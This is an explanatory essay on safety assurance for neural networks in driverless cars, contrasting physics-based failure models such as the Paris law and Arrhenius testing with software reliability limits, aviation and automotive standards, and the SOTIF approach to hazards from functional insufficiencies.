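# Safety assurance for neural networks without physics-based failure models

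## What a physics-based failure model gives an engineer

Safety assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough to use and arguing from that evidence to a decision. For aircraft, bridges and circuit boards, much of the evidence comes from failure models, which are rules that give a part's time to failure or failure rate from its material, its design and the load on it. An engineer who knows the alloy of a wing spar, the largest crack an inspector could miss and the stress of an ordinary flight can estimate how many flights the spar has left without flying the aeroplane until it breaks.

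Neural networks have no comparable failure model. Driverless cars, for example, use them to detect pedestrians in camera images, but nobody can yet calculate from a network's design how often it will miss a pedestrian. Manufacturers and regulators still have to decide whether the car may go on the road, so they rely instead on process standards, statistics on miles driven, simulation, and protective design around the network. These substitutes are hard to judge without a clear idea of what a physics-based failure model provides, and such models are less tidy than their reputation suggests.

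### Faults, failures and hazards

A failure happens when a part or a whole system stops doing its job. A fault is a defect or abnormal state that can cause a failure, such as a crack in a bracket or a wrong line in a program, and it can exist for years without doing so. A hazard is a situation that could hurt someone, such as a car braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Failure modes are the different ways a part can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open or shut, with opposite consequences. According to *Failure Modes*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, American military programmes of the 1950s and 1960s made contractors list every failure mode they could anticipate, and nearly every systematic safety analysis still starts from such a list.

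The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operating time among the copies that still work. Electronics engineers often measure it in FIT, which IEEE's *Product Reliability* gives as failures per billion device-hours. If the rate stays constant, its inverse is the mean time between failures, or MTBF, so a rate of one failure per 10,000 hours gives an MTBF of 10,000 hours. The name misleads people, because at a constant rate about 63% of parts fail before reaching the MTBF.

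Much of what follows depends on the difference between random and systematic failure. A random failure comes from physical wear or chance damage, and it affects individual copies of a part at different times. Two bearings from the same box, for example, wear out in different months. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs in every copy whenever the same conditions recur. If a navigation program divides by zero at the date line, every aircraft running it will hit the error there, and replacing one copy of the program with another will not fix it.

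A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and the output might be a score for "pedestrian". The network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, which engineers set by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. The developers collect examples with known answers, start from random weights, and run the examples through the network. A quantity called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the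 loss, makes that change, and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. The result is a file of numbers, and every car on the same software version carries an identical copy.

### From a stress to a lifetime

Metal can break under a load far below the one that would snap it in a single pull, if the load is repeated often enough. This is called fatigue, and the oldest tool for analyzing it is the stress-life curve, or S-N curve. A laboratory repeatedly loads a set of similar specimens, each at its own fixed stress S, and counts the cycles N until each one breaks. On logarithmic axes, the points often fall near a straight line over the middle of the range, with specimens lasting longer at lower stress. Some steels have a stress level below which specimens last more or less indefinitely.

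An S-N curve is measured under constant loads, but loads in service vary. Miner's rule accounts for this by adding up the fraction of the part's life used at each stress level. If a part would last N₁ cycles at stress S₁, each cycle at that stress uses up 1/N₁ of its life. The rule predicts failure when the sum n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … reaches 1, where n is the number of cycles the part has seen at each level. Take a bracket that would last a million cycles at 100 MPa (megapascals, the unit of stress) and 100,000 at 200 MPa. After 400,000 cycles at the lower stress and 30,000 at the higher, the sum is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which leaves room for another 300,000 cycles at the lower stress. The rule is crude because it leaves out the order of the loads, which matters in real metal since a single large overload can slow the later growth of a crack. Even so, a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator,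 on work done between 2009 and 2013 found that most small private aircraft had a design life calculated this way, with crack-growth analysis as an option for newer designs.

The crack-growth calculation starts from the assumption that the part already has a crack. Its central formula is the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the crack length and N the number of load cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how much the stress around the crack tip changes during each cycle. It equals YΔσ√(πa), where Δσ is the stress range and Y is a factor for the geometry. C and m are found by testing. According to Engineering Library's *Fatigue Crack Growth and Life Prediction*, both depend on the material, the environment, the temperature and the ratio of lowest to highest stress, and m lies between 2 and 4 for many engineering materials. The law holds only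 for intermediate values of ΔK. Long cracks do not grow below a threshold value, and near the material's fracture toughness they grow much faster than the law predicts.

A worked case shows how much comes out of so little. Let C be 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m), m = 3, Y = 1 and the stress range 100 MPa, with a crack of 1 mm that becomes dangerous at 20 mm. At the start ΔK is 5.6 MPa√m and the crack grows by less than two billionths of a metre per cycle. At 20 mm ΔK is 25 and growth is about 90 times faster. Adding up the cycles in between means integrating the law from the first length a₀ to the last length a₁:

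N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) / (C · Δσ³ · π^1.5)

With lengths in metres, the numerator is 2 × (31.6 − 7.1), or about 49, and the denominator is 5.57 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a life of about 880,000 cycles. The stress is cubed in the denominator, so doubling it divides the life by eight, to 110,000 cycles.

The same calculation gives the inspection interval. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack once it reaches 5 mm. Growth from 5 mm to 20 mm takes about 254,000 cycles, so inspecting every 125,000 cycles gives them at least two chances to catch it. Waiting until the crack is large would leave less time to find it, because growth accelerates. The crack takes 333,000 cycles to grow from 1 mm to 2 mm, but only 105,000 to grow from 10 mm to 20 mm.

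Electronics fail in other ways, many of them chemical, and heat speeds chemistry up. The Arrhenius formula gives the acceleration factor between a hot test and cooler use:

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.6 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier of the reaction that destroys the part. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 125°C and use at 55°C, the factor is about 78. A thousand hours (six weeks) in the oven is then equivalent to almost nine years in the field. The main appeal of a failure model is that a short, harsh test can stand in for long, mild use, and developers of driving systems would very much like an equivalent for road miles.

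### From parts to a system

To get from the failure rates of parts to a figure for the whole machine, engineers draw a fault tree, with the unwanted event at the top and the combinations of part failures that could cause it below. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough, and the engineer adds their probabilities if they are small. Under an AND gate, all of the causes must occur together, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities.

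A power steering system might have two pumps, either of which can do the job, and one controller. Each pump fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, or about 1 in 1,000 over a ten-hour day. The controller fails with probability 5 in a million over the same period. The probability that both pumps fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The driver loses steering assistance if both pumps fail or the controller does, so the total probability is 6 in a million. The fault tree also shows that the controller accounts for five-sixths of the risk, so money is better spent on improving it than on adding a third pump. These results hold only if the pumps fail independently. If one batch of dirty fluid could stop both, the probability of losing both would be higher than the multiplication gives.

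In the best practice, the numbers at the bottom of the tree come from tests that start with the materials. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how builders of aircraft engines usually work. They first use experimental rigs to establish the properties and limits of the material for a part such as a turbine blade. Then they design and test larger parts, such as bearings, one at a time. They assemble the engine last, when they understand the failure modes well enough to isolate any remaining problems easily. The shuttle's main engine was instead designed and put together all at once. When cracks appeared in its turbine blades, engineers could not tell whether flawed metal, the oxygen atmosphere, thermal stress or vibration had caused them, and using a complete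 engine to find out was extremely expensive.

### How much of it is physics

Physics-based failure models rely on test data more than descriptions of the field tend to suggest. IEEE's *Physics Of Failure* describes predicting time to failure "from first principles", but the C and m of the Paris law are fitted to test data, the S-N curve consists entirely of test data, and the activation energy in the Arrhenius formula is usually fitted too. Small errors in these numbers greatly change the predicted lifetime. With E at 0.5 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the thousand oven hours represent two and a half years of use, and with E at 0.9 they represent about thirty.

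Fatigue predictions are also inaccurate in practice. Naval Research Reviews (1998) reported that components still failed early and unpredictably despite better materials and inspections, because loads vary in service, chemical environments change the growth rate, short cracks behave differently from long ones, nobody knows the size and location of every defect, and nobody can predict how long a crack takes to start. In the worked example above, changing only the initial crack size from one millimetre to half a millimetre raises the predicted life from 880,000 cycles to 1.35 million.

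The Challenger accident of January 1986 is the standard warning against trusting a fitted formula outside its range. Hot gas escaped from one of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters through a joint that two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had found eroded rings on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, and had made a model to predict the depth of the erosion. Feynman wrote of this model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" It used reasonable thermodynamics to calculate the heat that a jet of gas delivers to the ring. To calculate how much rubber that heat would remove, the modellers borrowed a formula suggested by data on a similar material. They had erosion rise as the 0.58 power of the heat because that exponent fitted best, but some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve and some at half of it.

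Analysts first put the maximum possible erosion of a Space Shuttle O-ring at 0.090 inches, then lowered it to 0.070. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches in April 1985. No one mentioned the mismatch at the next top-level flight readiness review. Officials also noted that a ring had eroded by a third of its radius on one flight, while a test ring had held until it was cut a full radius deep, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, it has no safety factor at all.

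Cold added a second danger to erosion, because cold rubber springs back slowly. When the motor lights, pressure opens the gap in the joint within 600 milliseconds, and a cold ring cannot expand fast enough to keep it sealed. The joint was at about 28°F (−2°C) at launch, give or take five degrees, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. In small-scale tests after the accident, the Presidential Commission found that rings under the tightest squeeze did not seal at 25°F, sealed only marginally at 40°F and 50°F, and sealed consistently only at 55°F and above. The temperature of the rubber does not appear in Feynman's account of the erosion formula.

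Simple statistics on the full flight record would have been a serious warning against launching Challenger, even without a theory of how rubber behaves. On the night before launch, managers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. Including the undamaged flights shows damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 at 63°F or colder. But the statistics could not settle what would happen 25 degrees below the coldest data point, where the damage might have levelled off or become much worse. Predicting that required some knowledge of how cold rubber behaves, and according to the commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the maker of the boosters, fully understood how the joint sealed.

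Electronics has a longer-running example in MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook of failure rates for electronic parts that the American military published from the 1960s. An engineer looks up a base rate for a part such as a transistor, multiplies it by factors for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment, and adds up the results for all the parts. The base rates and factors came from regression on field failures, on the assumption that each rate stays constant over time. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, report that when engineers extended the model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted a mean time between failures of 13 seconds. In a 1987 test of army radios from nine vendors, one set with a predicted 2,000 hours between failures achieved 51, while another with a predicted 2,304 achieved 6,903, so the handbook was no use even for ranking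 the bids. A survey of American defence systems by Jais, Werner and Das (2013), in *Reliability Predictions*, found ratios of predicted to demonstrated life from 1.2 to 218.

Peter and his co-authors work at the University of Maryland centre that promotes physics-of-failure methods, so they are not neutral. But the field data come from many groups, and both General Motors and the US Army eventually told suppliers to stop using the handbook. A catalogue still lists the handbook, NPFC's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), as active, "for guidance only". The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic Parts* (2025) still compares its traditional figures with modernised ones.

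The critique cites two surveys from the 1990s in which failed parts accounted for only 22% and 16% of electronic system failures. The rest came from causes such as design, manufacturing, software and management. A perfect physical model of every component would therefore have covered less than a quarter of the failures in either survey. Peter and colleagues also concede that physical models can struggle to handle several stresses at once and to combine many competing failure modes into a figure for a complex system. Although a fault tree's arithmetic is exact, many important causes of failure have no rate to enter into it.

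### What the physics adds to the curve

Even if the Paris law and the handbook both come from regression, the physics still helps, mainly by giving an engineer a reason to expect the fitted curve to hold under new conditions and a way to tell which ones.

Elasticity theory shows that the stresses close to the tip of a sharp crack always form the same pattern and differ only in strength. ΔK measures the range of that strength. A crack in a hand-sized laboratory specimen and a crack in a wing skin should therefore grow at the same rate if ΔK, the alloy, the stress ratio, the temperature and the surrounding air are the same, so engineers can apply a measurement on the specimen to an aircraft nobody has built yet. The theory also shows that this should fail when a crack is about as small as the grains of the metal, because the theory treats the metal as a smooth elastic material, which is no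 longer accurate at that scale. Short cracks are on the navy's list of reasons for missed predictions.

The oven test works in a similar way. Its factor of 78 is valid only if the same reaction destroys the part at 125°C as at 55°C. Engineers can check this without waiting nine years by cutting open the parts that failed in the oven. If they find that the plastic melted, the factor is invalid. They could not check the 13-second figure for the memory chip this way, because the handbook formula was not based on any process that would make a chip with more memory cells fail sooner.

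Feynman reported that the FAA was considering whether to give engine makers credit for the time between a turbine blade cracking and breaking. It would do so only if the makers analysed that period "through known models within a known range of experience and with materials thoroughly tested". He said the shuttle engine met none of those conditions. An inspector can check whether an engine meets them, because the alloy, temperature and stress range are all measurable.

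## Why software and neural networks have no such model

Software has no alloy, temperature or stress range for an inspector to measure. A program does not crack or corrode, and a copy that has run for ten years works as well as one installed this morning. The chip that runs the program can overheat or wear out, and the Arrhenius formula is useful for the chip but not for the program.

Some engineers concluded that a failure rate has no meaning for software, since a program is either correct or incorrect. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why a rate still makes sense. The outside world feeds the program a stream of inputs that nobody can predict exactly, and every so often one of them triggers a fault. The failures therefore arrive at random even though the program never changes.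 If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

Engineers already use this exponential form for electronic parts with a constant failure rate, which here equals Kp. But p depends on the inputs as much as on the program. The navigation program that divides by zero at the date line has a failure rate of zero on an aircraft that flies only within Europe. No formula gives p from the text of a program the way the Paris law gives crack growth from the alloy and the stress, so engineers have to measure p.

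### A billion hours of testing

For large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives one derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures each, or 100 in total. If none of these is to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than once in a billion flight hours (ten million times 100).

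Nobody can wait long enough to measure a rate that low. A unit that fails once in a billion hours runs for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, at one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, so a single unit would take about 1.14 million years to fail on average. Ten thousand units tested in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one failure on average, and one failure is weak evidence for a rate.

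Testers can also argue from the absence of failures. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need that chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives 300 million hours for a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence, or 460 million at 99%. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the number of failure-free miles a driverless car would need.

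In the same year as Butler and Finelli, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in a paper on ultra-high dependability. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. If an assessor starts by treating every rate as equally likely, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. An assessor with a more favourable starting belief gets better odds, but the claim then depends mostly on that belief.

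Developers fix the bugs they find, so the failure record ought to improve over time, and a reliability growth model extrapolates from that improvement. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the six points fairly well. On that line, each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour flight. If that trend continued, testers would have to find and remove 23 bugs to reach that probability, and the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000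 years. Even these figures assume that a line fitted to six points stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude.

Small programs are an exception because testers can try every possible input. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has only 2²⁷, or 134 million, possible inputs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could try all 134 million inputs in about four hours, which would show whether the program meets its specification without any statistics.

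### Rigour in place of a rate

Standards bodies could not ask for a measured failure rate, so they asked for careful work. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's 2024 guidance on aircraft system safety, treats design errors as possible causes of failures but not as failures themselves. It addresses them through "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation.

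The details for aircraft software are in DO-178B and its 2012 successor, DO-178C, which mostly adds supplements on newer methods. The manufacturer assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. DO-178B has 66 objectives for Level A (where a failure could be catastrophic), 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The objectives cover work such as reviews, test plans and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, and none of them is a failure rate.

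IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, they range from fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 to fewer than 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a rate for the whole function, hardware and software together, but does not require anyone to show that the software achieves its part. It recommends development methods instead. ISO 26262, the version for cars, uses levels A to D, based on how severe a hazard is, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. Like IEC 61508, it handles software by prescribing methods.

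The tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure is a hundred times lower than for the next category down, yet Level A has only one more objective than Level B. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness gives assurance of a lower failure rate, and says the question has received little attention. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, argue that following a standard's prescriptions for a level does not justify claiming the failure rate attached to it, because programs from the same process can differ widely. They cite two systems built for very high reliability. The space shuttle's first flight software had a start-up bug with a more than 1% chance of occurring, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a bug that was certain to destroy the mission.

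Even without a failure model, software reliability can be measured by testing if the target is modest enough. Failures are random as long as the inputs are, and nuclear regulators typically ask for enough random testing to support a failure probability below one in 1,000 demands. Ladkin and Littlewood think such evidence should be routine, but they set strict conditions. A client might offer a log of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, several times what SIL 3 requires. The log supports a SIL 3 claim only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. For example, some programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. If that combination never came up in the old application but occasionally does in the new one, the log provides no evidence about how the program will behave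 in that mode. Even the developers may not know every input that matters. In one assessment, they insisted that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Bertolino and Strigini's own answer is to ask how likely the program is to be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a dangerous way however long it ran. Rushby writes the connection with failure as

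P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Careful work lowers the first factor, and testing puts an upper bound on the second. Nuclear regulators in effect set the first to 1 and rely on testing, while aviation authorities set the second to 1 and rely on careful work. A 90% chance of perfection guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failure over any number of flights, which a low failure rate does not. But Bertolino and Strigini find a claim of likely perfection plausible only for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for narrow properties that have been formally proved.

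The approach has a good record in aviation, though nobody knows exactly why. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. From less serious incidents, he estimated that recent flight software failed at a rate of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and he suspected that the industry's experience and caution partly explained the good record. He also found that essentially all the known failures came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that pattern because the flight-control software responded as designed to a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

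Leaving software without a failure rate also distorts the fault tree. In Ashmore's example, a program is backed up by a mechanical part that fails with probability 1 in 100, and a separate third part fails with probability 1 in 100,000. Some analysts assign the program a token failure probability such as 10⁻³¹. The third part then appears to account for all the risk, so engineers work on improving it. If the program really fails 1 time in 100, it and its backup fail together 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part.

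### No requirement to check and no code to read

Wrong requirements are the weak point of flight software, and a neural network that looks for pedestrians has no complete requirement at all. A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is incomplete because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixel values are pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people partly hidden by something they are carrying. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the training examples are in effect the specification. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible image, and some of it is wrong, because the people who label the images sometimes miss an object or give it the wrong label.

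The checks in DO-178B also lose most of their value when applied to neural networks. At Level A, testers must write tests from the requirements and show that these exercise the branches in the code. Rushby notes that, besides testing the code thoroughly, this forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the program and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A neural network has hardly any branches. It does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can exercise every line of the program while revealing almost nothing about what the network will do with the next one. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and a reviewer cannot tell which requirement a particular weight serves or whether its value should be 0.0173 or 0.0174.

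Ashmore's brute-force method does not help either. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are far more possible images than any computer could test. Verification therefore relies on testing a sample. The safety argument then has to assume that the network behaves sensibly between the samples, for example that it will recognise a pedestrian in an image similar to several pedestrian images it classified correctly.

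### What test scores miss

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, show that this assumption can fail badly. The change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice, and researchers have also fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. The National Academies report that the best networks had not got much above 70% accuracy on a long-running public benchmark for resisting such attacks.

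Simple arithmetic explains part of the effect. Suppose a network only multiplied each of those 150,000 numbers by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and added the products. Changing every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total would add 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.04. A tester who added random noise to images would see almost no effect and might conclude that the network was stable. Real networks are more complicated. For some of them, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but the proofs cover only narrow kinds of change and the methods do not scale to large networks.

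Most road users are not trying to fool the camera, so shortcuts may matter more than deliberate attacks in ordinary driving. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training data for the wrong reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied mainly on snow in the background to identify bears. Suppose 95% of the bear photographs in a collection show snow and 95% of the dog photographs do not. A network that detects only snow will score 95% on that collection, and about 95% on the test set if the developers took the test photographs from the same collection. Engineers can check for this shortcut by changing the background and seeing whether the answer changes, but they first have to suspect that the network is using the background.

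Learned controllers can depend just as closely on the conditions they were trained in. The National Academies cite a racing drone whose controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the drone.

Even two networks trained by the same method can differ in ways the test score does not show. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Networks in the same group scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied more on harder tests, such as blurred images or retinal photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set. They called this problem underspecification because the data and the training method leave many different networks equally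 acceptable, and the random numbers determine which one the developer gets. An engineer can learn a good deal about one specimen of an alloy by fatigue-testing another, but much less about one network by testing another from the same training program.

### Retraining and the fleet

The obvious remedy after a failure is to add similar examples to the training data and retrain, but this can introduce new errors. Fixing a bug in conventional software can too, but reviewers can see which lines changed and which other parts of the program use them, whereas retraining can change every weight. Suppose the old network got 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new network may have corrected 20 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 60 and introduced 40. The second case is worse if the new errors are on images of children and the corrected ones were on images of traffic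 cones.

Developers cannot leave a working network unchanged. The National Academies expect systems on open roads to keep encountering new kinds of vehicles and objects, and to need regular retraining to handle them. The evidence gathered on each version then applies only partly to the next, and nobody has a rule for how much carries over.

Because all the cars in a fleet share one network, the size of the fleet matters too. Bertolino and Strigini consider a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips in total. Even if the probability of failure is one in a billion per trip, the fleet has only a 5% chance of never having a failure. The failures may also come close together, without the early warning that a maker gets from scattered bearing failures. A network that cannot recognise pedestrians in heavy snow could fail in hundreds of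 cars on the first snowy morning, and a second copy of the network in the same car would miss the same pedestrians. However, sharing a network also means that a single failure can reveal a flaw in a million cars and a single update can correct it in all of them, provided the update does not introduce a new flaw.

The table compares the main uses of a physical failure model with what engineers can do for software and for neural networks.

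| What a physical failure model allows | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a failure rate before use, from design, material and load | Not possible from the code. Testing can establish modest rates for a known mix of inputs. | Not possible from the weights. Testing has the same limits, and the mix of inputs on open roads keeps changing. |
| Using a short, harsh test in place of long, mild use | Possible only by running faster than real time, or by trying every input of a small program. | Developers can replay images quickly, but no known factor converts difficult images into years of ordinary driving. |
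| Applying a measurement on one specimen to another part | Exact for identical copies with the same mix of inputs. | Also exact for identical copies, but unreliable between networks from the same training recipe. |
| Checking that a part is within the range where the model holds | Partly possible, where the requirements state the range and the program can check its inputs. | Difficult. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs make errors too, and developers cannot fully test them before use. |
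| Finding damage before it causes a failure | Nothing wears out, but reviewers can look for faults in the code. | Nothing wears out, and reviewers cannot read the weights. |
| Tracing a failure to its cause and confirming the repair | Usually possible, down to a line of code or a requirement. | Often guesswork, and retraining may cause failures elsewhere. |
| Multiplying the failure probabilities of duplicate parts | Invalid for identical copies, which fail on the same inputs. | Invalid for the same reason, both within one car and across the fleet. |

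## How the SOTIF standard handles hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, deals with faults, such as a short circuit in a sensor or code that departs from its specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) is a specification for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. In one of its examples, a person on a skateboard crosses the road in front of a car. The camera works, and the software recognises the shape as a pedestrian but then discards it because pedestrians do not move that fast. Every part has done what its designers specified, so an engineer looking for faults would not find one. A separate braking system with its own sensors prevents the collision.

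Engineers who follow ISO 26262 assume that a function is safe if it works as intended, and look for faults that would stop it from doing so. In its 2021 draft of the full SOTIF standard, ISO acknowledges that one could also call a gap in the design a systematic fault. But checking a product against its specification does not help when the specification is wrong or, as with pedestrian detection, incomplete.

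Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough. This shortcoming is called a functional insufficiency. It can lie in the specification, like the rule about walking speed, or in the performance, like a camera that cannot see through fog. A triggering condition is something in the driving scene that sets off the insufficiency, such as the skateboard or the fog. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), a doctoral thesis supported by the car supplier Bosch, describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency, which can then lead to hazardous behaviour.

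ISO published the 2019 document as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, and aimed it mainly at driver-assistance systems. The full standard of the same title (2022) covers every level of automation and adds a chapter on monitoring cars after sale. In the 2019 text, only the objectives are binding. A manufacturer may choose its own methods and can claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it has met them.

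### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The SOTIF standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Area 1 holds known safe scenarios, Area 2 known unsafe ones, Area 3 unknown unsafe ones, and Area 4 unknown safe ones.

A scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2 when somebody discovers it, for example when a test car brakes sharply for an empty drinks can. It then moves to Area 1 when engineers improve the function or restrict its use. In ISO's example, a car could park itself with a large object sticking out of the open boot. The manufacturer can remove the danger by allowing automatic parking only when the boot is closed.

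Scenarios can also become unsafe again. Adee points out that new unknown hazards can appear whenever the system or its surroundings change, and the surroundings are already changing as delivery robots join the traffic. Retraining a network can make it fail on a scenario it used to handle, which puts that scenario in Area 3 until somebody retests it. Besides conditions nobody has thought of, Area 3 includes combinations of familiar conditions, such as dense traffic and partly hidden cars, and familiar conditions to which nobody has tested the car's response.

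### The procedure, with automatic braking as the example

The process starts with a description of the function, its sensors and their known limits, and its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it should work. ISO works through the whole process for automatic emergency braking (AEB), in which a radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead and the car brakes if a collision seems imminent.

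The engineers then list hazards, leaving the causes for later. One hazard of AEB is that the car brakes hard for no reason in heavy traffic and the car behind runs into it. The engineers rate how badly people could be hurt and how well they could control the situation. If nobody would be hurt, or people could generally control the situation, the engineers take the hazard no further. In the braking example, the driver of the braking car can do nothing, and the driver behind may be too close to stop.

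The acceptance criterion then defines how much risk may remain. A common choice is the French principle GAMAB, "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be significantly riskier overall than comparable existing ones. A manufacturer may therefore release a system that makes one hazard worse if it reduces others enough to compensate. A criterion can also be qualitative. The 2021 draft suggests comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already manage. The validation target turns the criterion into something testers can measure, such as a distance driven without a false alarm.

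Engineers look for triggering conditions by identifying scenes that would expose each component's known weaknesses, and by working out which components would perform poorly in the conditions found on the road. For example, a heavy woollen coat can impair ultrasonic sensors, and a camera system may brake for the picture of a running child that some towns paint on the road to slow drivers down. For the AEB radar, ISO lists manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans, all of which can return an echo like one from an obstacle.

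Under the ISO standard, a triggering condition can be left unaddressed only if the chance of a hazardous event is below the target and there is no scenario in which a particular car fails every time. For example, a bridge that always makes the car brake may hardly affect the fleet average, but it is a serious problem for someone who drives under it twice a day.

If a condition is unacceptable, engineers change the function. They can add a different type of sensor, switch the function off outside its ODD, or hand control to the driver with a warning. In the AEB example, they limit how hard and how long the car may brake. False alarms remain as frequent as before, but the resulting collisions are milder.

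In verification, engineers test the car in known hazardous scenarios, on a track, in simulation or on the road. In ISO's example, they eliminate every known cause of false braking except a moving drinks can. They accept that cause because they assume it is very rare, though ISO gives no figure.

Validation is the search for unknown scenarios. It includes long drives in conditions that represent the market where the car will be sold, tests with random inputs, and trips to difficult places. ISO suggests Naples, Bangkok and Seoul at rush hour for their traffic, and Las Vegas at night for its lights. It also suggests telling test drivers that they are evaluating the sound system, so that they drive normally.

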